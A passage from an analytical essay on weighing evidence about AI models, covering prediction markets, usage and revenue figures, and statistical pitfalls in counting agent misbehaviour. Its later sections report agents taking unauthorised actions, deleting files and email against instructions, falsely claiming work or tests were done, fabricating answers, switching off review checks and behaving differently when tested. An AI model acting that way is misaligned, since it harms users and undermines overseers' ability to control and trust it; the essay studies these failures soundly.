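The cost figures can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the token cost of the company's August solutions at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each, and added that OpenAI hadn't said how often it had spent that much without finding a solution. For the October results, Leech and colleagues guessed $100 to $1,000 each. If the failures cost as much as the successes, including them makes the cost about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

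Beyond the official benchmark run, Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra several more times on most of the 68 problems, often with larger budgets. It solved five problems at least once. They reported that the cheapest successful attempts on those five cost about $1,600 in total, while all the attempts cost more than $220,000.

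## Prediction markets, usage shares and share prices as evidence

Traders, customers and investors also judge AI models, and they lose money when they are wrong. Their judgments affect prediction market odds, a model's share of usage, share prices and company revenue, but each of these figures also depends on things other than a model's quality, such as the terms of a bet or the price of a rival product. News reports nonetheless often treat the figures as showing which company is ahead.

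### How a price becomes a probability

On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has probability *q* can expect to make *q* − *p* dollars on a share that costs *p* dollars. People buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, so the price is a rough average of traders' opinions, weighted by how much money they put in.

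The site then has to turn two prices into one percentage. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered bets on the company's value at its stock-market debut. For the range from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion, a "yes" share cost 68.3 cents and a "no" share 37.3 cents. Buying "no" has the same effect as selling "yes" at 62.7 cents (100 − 37.3). The midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3 is 65.5, which rounds to the 66% the site displayed.

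The gap between the two prices matters more for unlikely outcomes. Polymarket displayed a 7% chance that the value would be between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. But a "yes" share cost 11.1 cents and a "no" share cost 96.8 cents, so a trader who put the probability anywhere between 3.2% and 11.1% had no reason to bet either way.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a price was right, since events priced at 80% should fail to happen one time in five. Markets tend to be more accurate when more people bet, as Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) points out, but about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is on sports. AI markets are small by comparison. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, put trading on them at around $20 million for August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.

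### The GPT-5 launch

Polymarket had a contract that month on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August. The rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, defined "best" as the highest Arena score in the text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with style control off. If companies tied, the first in alphabetical order would win, which favoured Google over OpenAI.

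When GPT-5 came out, Google's chances in a prediction market jumped from about 25% to about 80%, according to a Hacker News discussion of the essay *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*. The essay's author thought this meant traders expected Google to announce a new model, Gemini 3, before the end of the month. A reader offered the simpler explanation that Google was already winning the bet, because with style control off, its existing Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1471 and GPT-5 scored 1462.

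Most people saw a different ranking, because Arena turns on style control by default, which adjusts for length and formatting. In that view GPT-5 was first, with what Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called a slight edge over Gemini. The same votes put a different model first when Arena did not make this adjustment.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, argued that the swing was still bad news for OpenAI, because traders had known the rules before the launch and had still expected GPT-5 to lead. This is sensible, but those expectations concerned one version of one ranking. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter users less, which may have lost it votes.

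The size of the swing is also misleading. With a 9-point lead, Gemini should win only about 51.3% of its battles against GPT-5, but the contract paid the same for a narrow win as for a wide one. If traders had expected the gap to change by the end of the month with a standard deviation of about 11 points, a 9-point lead would have justified a price of about 80%, ignoring new releases. Google kept its lead, and Accrue's *Will OpenAI be the best AI model in the world* shows Google's contract at 100% and those of the other listed companies at zero.

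### What "best model" means in a contract

The rules have changed since then, but most of these contracts still depend on Arena.

| Contract | What determines the winner |
|---|---|
| Polymarket, August 2025 | Highest Arena score, style control off |
| A parallel contract, December 2025 | Highest Arena score, style control on |
| Polymarket, end of 2026 | Highest Arena rank, then score, style control off |
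| Kalshi coding contract, end of 2026 | Highest coding average on LiveBench |

The second rule comes from Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* and the third from Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*. In late September, Humphries (2026) confirmed in *Best AI Model Odds* that Polymarket would settle both its October and end-of-2026 contracts with style control off. Orrery reproduces a July contract on individual models that also used Arena's rank column with style control off.

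The prices of such contracts are forecasts of the Arena ranking, so they can't serve as an independent check on it. A trader who is sure that voters overrate long answers should still bet on the model that writes them. A news report that cites both a model's Arena score and its odds of being "best" counts the same votes twice.

In autumn 2026, the odds differed sharply from other evidence. On 27 September, Humphries reported an 8% chance that Google would have the best model in October. By 13 October, the chance had risen to 70%, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%, according to the Taiwanese news article *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). 吳 interpreted Google's lead as a sign of confidence in its research. But less than six weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Traders could be very impressed by that result and still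 expect Arena's visitors to prefer another company's answers.

The Kalshi contract is less circular, because LiveBench scores answers to test questions and changes the questions regularly so that models can't memorise them. It still covers only one coding benchmark. In August 2026, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that Anthropic's contract was trading near 60 cents, with Claude Fable 5 leading the table by two points. A forecasting panel gave Anthropic only a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, partly because OpenAI might release a new coding model before the deadline. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, which would make every share on offer worthless.

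Traders react quickly to new models. In *Prediction markets*, Kubinec followed Kalshi's contract on which company would lead Arena at the end of 2025. OpenAI was the favourite when trading opened in November 2024. Grok's odds reached 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the time Grok 3 came out, and Google's passed 91% after it released Gemini 3. Kubinec questioned how rational traders were, though. Polymarket prices implied a 36% chance that somebody would buy Anthropic by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance for OpenAI, although both were already so valuable that a takeover would have been very difficult.

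### Traders with inside knowledge

Some prediction market traders know more than the public. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to place bets on sites including Polymarket, according to a February 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the firing. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades.

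In other cases, insider trading is only suspected. Ground News reported that 13 newly created accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* described a handful of accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. Kubinec doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk their job for so little. The firing shows that at least one employee took such a risk, though nobody has publicly connected it to these bets.

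Unusual Whales, a company that tracks trading, flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar bets were made in total, because a new account that bets heavily and wins looks suspicious afterwards, but hardly anyone examines the ones that lose.

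Some supporters of prediction markets welcome insiders because their trades make prices more accurate. That accuracy is only partly useful for checking a developer's claims, because what an employee knows still comes from inside the company. The known and suspected insider trades also mostly concern release dates, which reveal very little about how good a model is.

Arena gives developers private scores before a launch, so an employee could also know how a new model is likely to rank. A trader could even try to change the ranking by rigging votes. About 130 extra wins would raise a model with 5,000 votes by 9 points, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini, according to the vote-rigging estimate given earlier. Someone who had bought $2,000 of OpenAI shares at 20 cents would have collected $10,000 if GPT-5 had finished first. None of the insider cases above involved rigged votes.

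Moving the odds may be cheaper than moving the ranking. By June 2026, Struct had recorded 89 traders and about $10,000 of volume on the end-of-2026 contract. In a market that small, one determined buyer can change the percentage that a journalist will quote.

### Counting what developers use

In April 2025, just after critics published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested using OpenRouter's rankings alongside Arena's. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to models from many companies and switch easily between them, and it publishes how many tokens each model handles. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes Karpathy's argument that these developers have real work to do, run their own private tests and lose out if they choose badly. Karpathy thought the rankings could become a "very difficult to game eval",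 but said OpenRouter did not yet have enough users or enough variety among them.

The two rankings differed sharply. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first on OpenRouter that month with 1.21 trillion tokens, but 20th on Arena. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led Arena at the start of April, was eighth on OpenRouter with 228 billion tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only just been added, which explains part of that gap.

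Price also explains part of the ranking. Two cheap models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, were second and third. A developer who has to sort a million emails may choose a cheap, adequate model over the best one. Karpathy described the choice as a combination of capability and cost, so a high token count is better evidence that a model is good value than that it is the best.

Developers can also give a model away to attract users. OpenRouter listed the free and paid versions of DeepSeek's V3 separately, with 441 billion tokens for the free version and 200 billion for the paid one, so more than two-thirds of the usage in those two entries was free. People using the free version may have thought V3 was the best model, or just the best free one.

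Willison's main objection was that one large customer could distort the ranking by switching models. In the April figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 170 billion tokens, so a customer who moved just over 85 billion from Claude to Gemini, about 7% of Claude's total, would have put Gemini first. Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of long requests. A programming tool that sends whole files with each question can use more tokens in a day than thousands of people asking for recipes.

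The customers are also not typical of AI users, because the ranking excludes people who use ChatGPT through its app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers have since replaced all the models in that table, but these objections apply to any similar count.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several tests.

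Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price change is due to a particular piece of news. They subtract the return the share would probably have had anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. The S&P 500 fell by about 1.5% that day. If β is 2 and α is close to zero, Nvidia should have fallen by about 3%, which leaves an abnormal fall of about 14 percentage points, far too large for an ordinary bad day.

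But this calculation can't show which claim investors believed. They might have concluded that R1 was as good as DeepSeek said, that it had cost very little to train, or that cheap training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Anyone could check the first, a capability claim, directly by downloading the model. The third, a forecast about Nvidia's customers, matters most for the share price. It doesn't follow from the other two, because companies might respond to cheaper training by training more models.

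Many people misunderstood the claim about cost. DeepSeek had estimated the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In a later post, *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz wrote that the "six million dollar model" story gave a false impression of the cost. He also thought that R1's attractive app, visible reasoning and new writing style had led people to overrate it, and that investors had suddenly noticed facts that were already public. The timing supports this last point, since DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month before the crash. That delay makes the crash less suited to an event study, which works best when investors react as soon as news arrives.

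After R1 came out, the odds in prediction markets that a Chinese model would take first place rose above 40%, but by December they had dropped to about 2%, according to Kubinec. When GPT-5 was released, by contrast, Mowshowitz noted that Nvidia's shares barely moved. Investors may have found the model about as good as they had expected, or they may have thought its quality would make little difference to Nvidia's chip sales.

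### OpenAI's revenue

Unlike token counts, revenue doesn't rise when a company gives its model away, but it does depend on how the company counts sales. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was about $20 billion higher than OpenAI's usual method would give, because the figure had been adjusted to include sales through partners in full.

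If a customer paid a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company kept $30, OpenAI could count the sale as $100 or as the $70 it received. Both methods are legitimate, but comparing companies that use different ones is misleading. Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so comparing its revenue directly with OpenAI's $50 billion would exaggerate Anthropic's position.

The $20 billion correction did not change OpenAI's models or the number of people paying for them. Even a correct figure is only weak evidence of quality, because customers may stay after signing a long contract or building their software around one company's products, and a company with more salespeople can sell more of the same model. Revenue does show that many customers think a product is worth its price, which helps check a claim that AI saves them money. Customers can still misjudge this, as the programmers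 in METR's first trial did when they thought AI had made them faster.

### Can any of these prices measure safety?

Usage and revenue can rise because a model is less safe. People liked the flattering version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests, and a customer who doesn't realise that an answer is dangerous has no reason to leave.

Investors have more reason to think about harm, because lawsuits and lost customers reduce profits. But a share price reflects only the part of the damage that the company would have to pay for. Suppose a company is worth $1.6 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than the $1.6 trillion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $16 billion, or 1% of the company's value. If investors learned that the risk was actually 2%, the shares should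 fall by only about another 1%, which would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary day's trading.

During a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American firm. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* used a contract that tracks Anthropic's expected value at its stock-market debut. That value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. Traders were estimating how much the government could hurt Anthropic's business, which could lose a large customer even if its models were perfectly safe.

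Insurance premiums could be more informative, because an insurer that underestimates the risk of harm has to pay for it. However, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. This suggests that they find the risks hard to estimate, not necessarily that they know the risks are high. The premium for a policy with a payout limit would also have the same problem as a share price, because it would not reflect any damage above the limit.

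A prediction market can address safety directly if the contract names a specific failure. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the site Manifold had a market on whether the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator would get round its safeguards on launch day. Mowshowitz thought the answer was obviously yes and was surprised that traders took several hours to agree. Such a contract is much closer to a safety claim than a bet on the Arena ranking. It also lets a skilled jailbreaker profit by betting on "yes" and then breaking the model. This is almost an advantage for jailbreaks, because the bet rewards finding the flaw, but nobody should offer the same reward for causing a real accident.

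These contracts can only cover failures that somebody will notice and report before the deadline. If a model gives bad advice that nobody notices, or hides a mistake in its work, traders have no event to bet on until someone examines how it behaves in ordinary use.

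## Arena's Alignment Index and other counts of misbehaviour in real use

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself. The log of a session contains the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and what it told the user. Anyone who compares the agent's actions with what it said can find out that it deleted a folder nobody had mentioned, or reported a test it never ran, even if the user noticed nothing.

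Arena began ranking agents in June 2026 and has collected many agent sessions. On 8 October it published the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of real use. In December it tested how often 15 models help with harmful requests. Both produce rates, which a collection of complaints can't, but the rates depend on which sessions Arena includes and how accurate the labels are.

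### What the index counts

IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the behaviours Arena looks for:

- Unauthorised action: the agent does something the user didn't ask for.
- False attribution: the agent credits a statement or a fact to the wrong source.
- Deceptive completion: the agent says it has finished a task when it hasn't.

A model's place in a combined ranking depends on how much each behaviour counts. Deleting a folder without permission may do permanent damage, which is worse than the annoyance of a misattributed quotation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A takes unauthorised actions in 1% of sessions and misattributes something in 4%, while model B's rate is 2% for both. If the behaviours count equally, B does better, with 4 penalty points to A's 5. If an unauthorised action counts five times as much, A does better, with 9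 points to B's 12.

Arena reports that newer models behave better, although even the leading ones still delete files without permission and claim to have run checks they never ran. Its summary names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models, though they were not the top three. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top, Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth, so Arena seems to have named the best model from each of three companies.

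The order of models in the Alignment Index is quite different from Arena's rankings of ability. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), as of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first, Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6.1 Sol thirteenth. Fable 5.2 came out a month after the Alignment Index, so the two lists don't cover exactly the same versions. Still, being good at programming evidently doesn't guarantee a high place in the Alignment Index.

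On the day it published the index, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, although Arena earns money from the labs it ranks.

### Whose sessions, and how long

In one recent week, Arena recorded 128,244 agent sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks. Research, planning, and work with images and video each made up just over 10%. The agent used at least one tool in 75.6% of sessions, ran shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) in 41.1%, and searched the web in 27.1%.

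An agent that runs no commands has little opportunity to delete anything. If the sessions in the index had the same mix, and 1% of them contained an unauthorised deletion by shell command, the rate among sessions where the agent ran shell commands would be about 2.4%. The higher figure is more relevant to a company choosing a programming agent, because the agent will run shell commands in nearly all of its sessions.

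Session length also affects the misbehaviour rate. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step, it will do so at least once in about 1% of 10-step sessions and nearly 10% of 100-step sessions. Two models that misbehave equally often in sessions of the same length can therefore have very different overall rates if people use them for different work. Suppose both misbehave in 1% of short sessions and 5% of long ones. The overall rate is 1.8% for a model with 80% short sessions and 4.2% for one with only 20%.

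Arena can avoid this by giving different models comparable tasks. It describes its general agent ranking as a causal evaluation, which tries to isolate the difference the model itself makes. That difference is much harder to isolate in logs from people who chose their own model.

### Rare failures and close rankings

If the 90,000 sessions were divided evenly, each of the 27 models would have about 3,300. A model with no failures in that many sessions could still have a true failure rate of almost 0.1%, by the 3/*n* estimate given earlier.

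More sessions help rule out rare failures, but progress is slow. The Coding Index draws on 1,064,228 sessions for 69 models, an average of about 15,400 each. A failure that never occurred in that many sessions could still have a rate of 0.02%. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 sessions, Arena would need about 300,000 sessions of that model without a failure.

Small differences between models are also hard to establish. Suppose two models are tested in 3,300 sessions each, and one misbehaves in 1% of them and the other in 1.5%. The second model appears to be 50% worse, but the gap of 0.5 percentage points is slightly less than two standard errors (0.27 points each). The models ranked sixth and ninth may therefore differ much less than their ranks suggest.

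### When the judge is wrong

At ten minutes a session, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work to read 90,000 sessions. Counts on this scale therefore depend in practice on judge models, which make mistakes of their own. The share of sessions that a judge flags is

share flagged = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

where *t* is the true rate of misbehaviour, *s* is the share of real cases the judge catches, and *f* is the share of clean sessions it wrongly flags. Take 100,000 sessions with a true rate of 0.9%, and a judge that catches every real case but wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions. It flags 900 real cases and 991 clean sessions, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

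The problem gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. This table gives the share of flags that are false, again for a judge that catches every real case:

| True rate of misbehaviour | Judge wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% of clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.9% | 52% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards to the true rate:

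*t* = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

But the estimated true rate is very sensitive to *f*. If the judge flags 1.9% of sessions, the true rate is about 0.9% when *f* is 1%, but only 0.4% when *f* is 1.5%. Measuring an *f* of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would mean checking about 9,500 clean sessions by hand.

Reading a random sample of the flagged sessions takes less work. A sample of 200 is enough to estimate the share of false flags to within about 7 percentage points. This doesn't reveal what the judge missed, though, and reading a few unflagged sessions won't reveal much either. If one in 200 unflagged sessions contains a real case of misbehaviour, a person who reads 100 of them has a 61% chance of finding none.

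If the judge wrongly flags every model equally often, the ranking stays the same but the relative differences shrink. Models with true rates of 0.5% and 1.5% would appear to have rates of about 1.5% and 2.5%. If it wrongly flags some models more often than others, the ranking can change. In September 2026 Arena reported that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. That finding concerns choosing between answers, and spotting misbehaviour may be different. But a judge that was lenient towards models from its own company would improve their ranking.

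### Nearly 9,000 coding sessions

In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own work. They looked for two behaviours, which they called overselling and monitor evasion, and put a lot of work into limiting false flags.

An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better tested than the log supports, even though an accurate statement would have been easy. An agent can oversell without intending to mislead anyone. Monitor evasion means that an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by switching off the tests a project runs before accepting new code. The researchers called a case severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and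 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion.

In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a software plan. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up an answer each time, then saved a file of "decisions" for other agents to follow. The user asked where the answers had come from. In another session, the project required someone to review new code before it went live. The agent removed the requirement, added its code and put the requirement back.

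Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed instructions drafted by Claude Fable. The researchers had revised these instructions after trying them on 100 random sessions and checking severe cases by hand. Whenever Claude Opus 5 found a severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best defence of the agent it could and decided whether the finding should stand.

A second opinion like this can greatly reduce the share of flags that are false. If the true rate is 0.9% and the first judge wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions, 52% of its flags are false. If the second model then overturns 90% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, that share falls to about 11%. This optimistically assumes that the two models make independent mistakes, when a log that is ambiguous to one will often be ambiguous to the other. The second model also looked only at sessions that the first had flagged as severe, so it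 could not recover any that the first had missed.

Some of the researchers' choices raise the rate and others lower it. They told the judge to assess each session at its worst moment, so a later apology or correction made no difference. An agent that told the user it had skipped a check still counted as evading it, unless the user had knowingly approved. A team that excused disclosed evasions would get a lower rate from the same sessions. The judge could call a case severe only on strong evidence in the log, which lowers the rate.

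The researchers warned against comparing models on these figures because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The overall rates can still help someone decide how closely to supervise an agent. At the public dataset's rate, a programmer who runs five sessions a day for 250 working days would have about 24 severe cases of monitor evasion a year, though they might not notice them all.

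### Does the model know it is a test?

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did when Apollo tested it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will have a misleadingly clean record, and more tests of the same kind won't fix that. Arena gave this as a reason for its index, arguing that fixed benchmarks stop working once models notice them. The researchers who read the coding sessions studied real use for the same reason.

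Real sessions avoid much of the problem because they contain no invented company or planted file for the model to notice. But Arena is well known for testing models, so a model could come to recognise its tools, and some visitors no doubt set traps to see what an agent will do. A model might also mistake an ordinary request for a test, or behave better whenever it expects someone to read the logs.

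Staged tests can give every model the same requests, so differences in users' work don't distort the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with a set of its own adversarial prompts. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It covers a different kind of failure from Arena's index, which is mostly about agents that overstep while doing something legitimate, so a model that refuses every request for malware could still delete the wrong folder.

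Rates of misbehaviour are often far higher in staged tests than in real use. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. Severe monitor evasion in the coding sessions was about a tenth as common. The difference may not mean that agents behave better in real use, because the two studies counted different behaviours and only one had a threshold for severity. A good test also includes a limit that the agent could exceed, while many real tasks don't. If a tenth of real sessions included a similar limit, and agents exceeded it 19.2% of the time, the overall rate would be 1.9%.

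Another drawback of counting misbehaviour in real use is that some users have already suffered the harm. OpenAI tries to get a similar count before release by replaying past coding tasks from its own staff. The new model takes over a task partway through, so the files and instructions it sees are real. Flags fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra, out of 54,218 tasks each. That drop is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

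At rates this low, the judge has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one clean task in 2,000, that would add about 27 false flags for each model. Astra would then have only about 7 real cases and Sol about 46, which is more than a sixfold improvement instead of a halving. False flags can therefore also make a new model look worse than it is.

A replay can't reproduce everything either. The person who set the original task can no longer answer questions or object, and a website or database may have changed since. Substitutes for them could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The new model also continues from its predecessor's work, so the replay may miss situations that the new model's own earlier choices would have led to.

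### Harmful requests from real conversations

Arena's December test also starts from real conversations, but reruns requests from them in an artificial setting. Ifeng (2026) reports that Arena picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse from 180,000 conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and other models judged whether they had helped.

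On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, helped in 3.6% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash helped by far the most often, in 44.2%.

These rates cover only harmful requests. The 735 requests were 0.4% of the conversations Arena searched. If those were all the harmful ones, a model that helped with 15% of them would help with a harmful request in about 0.06% of conversations.

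Repeated attempts got help less often than they would have if every run had the same, independent chance of success. At 15% per run, someone who tried five times would get help at least once with probability 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. The actual figure was 28.8%. Large differences between models explain part of the gap, but there is also a gap within a single model. M3.1 Flash helped at least once with 68.3% of the requests, while five independent tries at 44.2% each would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

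So the failures cluster in certain requests. Both averages would fit a simple pattern in which the models never help with about 70% of requests and help about half the time with the other 30%. If this is roughly right, one refusal lowers the chance that the model helps on the next run from 15% to about 9%, because the request is now more likely to be one that the model always refuses.

Clustering also makes the results less precise than they would be with 3,675 independent runs per model. At a rate of 15%, independent runs would give a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. With the pattern above, it is about 1 point, because repeating a request five times adds less information than trying five new ones. The large gaps between models are still far too big to be due to chance.

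The models helped with 18.9% of requests involving fraud and 11.6% of those involving cyberattacks. Perhaps this is because a request to write a persuasive email looks more innocent than a request to break into a server, even when the email is meant for fraud.

A model's first step strongly predicted what it would do. When it began with a tool call, it went on to help 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it first replied in words. Together with the 15% average, these figures imply that about half of the runs began with a tool call. Requiring every agent to write something before it acts might achieve little, because a model that has already recognised a harmful request will naturally reply with a refusal, so its caution may be what causes it to write first.

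In 29.5% of cases, the model had already used a tool before it refused. This may be harmless, since a tool call may only list the files in a folder. But on a real computer, an agent could also send the first of ten fraudulent emails before refusing.

The judge's errors matter little for M3.1 Flash but more for Inkling 2 Small, the safest model. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, more than a quarter of Inkling 2 Small's 3.6% rate comes from those mistakes.

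Arena calls the results a preview. Nobody replied to the agents during the runs, whereas a real fraudster could rephrase a refused request or claim to be a researcher. The sandbox might also have looked artificial to some models, which could have made them either more careful or less careful. The current table can't show whether open models are more compliant than closed ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next.

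### Reports without a denominator

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles recounts that the agent began deleting messages and kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

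The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much bigger, and the software seems to have dropped her instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The test inbox had in effect served as a pilot, but it was too small to trigger the fault.

When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This apparent confession is poor evidence of what happened, because a model asked about a mistake will often produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. If the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, the agent couldn't have considered it when it deleted the mail.

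One authenticated report is enough to refute a claim that an agent never ignores an instruction to wait. It can also reveal a type of failure that nobody had thought to test for. But even with many such reports, we can't estimate a failure rate without some idea of how many people were using the agent.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

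The 57% figure doesn't measure how often overreaching agents also deceive people. People are more likely to publish a case with a cover-up because it makes a better story, while an agent that edits one extra file may not seem worth mentioning. METR started the list for a report on the risks from advanced AI and adds new cases as it finds them, so the total also depends on how hard METR looks.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. This is reassuring about those agents but is very weak evidence about agents in general, because METR would probably never have heard of an agent that successfully wiped its logs. Even if the 44 cases were a random sample, finding no such event would be compatible with a rate of almost 7%.

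The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has collected users' posts about scheming, in which an AI system appears to pursue hidden aims or deceive the person it works for. A case enters the collection only if the user notices it, thinks it worth posting and describes it in words that the collectors search for. All three can change while the models stay the same. Suppose 10 million sessions a month contain 1,000 such cases, and the collectors find posts about 1 in 100 of them, or 10 posts. If usage doubles and users become twice as likely to post, the collectors will find 40, even though the rate of cases per session hasn't changed.

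A post may also leave out context. If an agent seems to threaten someone, the user may have told it earlier to play a villain, which only the full log would show.

### Better ways to report a flaw

Software companies have long had procedures for dealing with outsiders who find security holes. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argued that AI developers lag far behind and proposed three changes. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when looking for them. Developers would set up programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and would legally protect people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass reports on to other companies that might be affected, since a prompt that gets round one model's safeguards often works on another's.

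A standard form would address some weaknesses of social media posts. A developer needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and tools it had, and the whole conversation. Anthropic's engineers had trouble with the complaints of August 2025 partly because they often couldn't see the conversations behind them.

Even a complete report can be hard to confirm, because a model may behave differently on the next attempt. If a prompt causes a failure 15% of the time, an engineer who tries it once has an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes 19 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A report that includes both the number of attempts and the number of failures helps the developer judge how many times to try.

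Legal protection matters because developers' terms of use can forbid the probing that uncovers flaws, and researchers may lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit. But making reporting easier will also bring more weak reports. Even mostly accurate reports overloaded curl's maintainers, and AI companies have far more users and a much vaguer definition of a flaw.

A developer can also start from one incident and search for others, as Anthropic did after finding that Claude had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of tests, training runs and similar internal work for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found four incidents, all already known, and no others as serious. In all four, Claude had been working on exercises from the same outside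 partner and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

The rate of four in 481 million, less than one in 100 million, is misleading because most of those transcripts came from work in which such an incident could hardly have happened. The useful denominator is the number of hacking exercises in which Claude could reach the internet despite being told it couldn't. That number must be far smaller than 481 million.

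The search found all four known cases again, which is a reasonable but small check on it. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. The first scan would also have missed any transcript that didn't contain the signs it looked for. Outsiders would need access to the transcripts, which Anthropic holds, to test these possibilities.

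## METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

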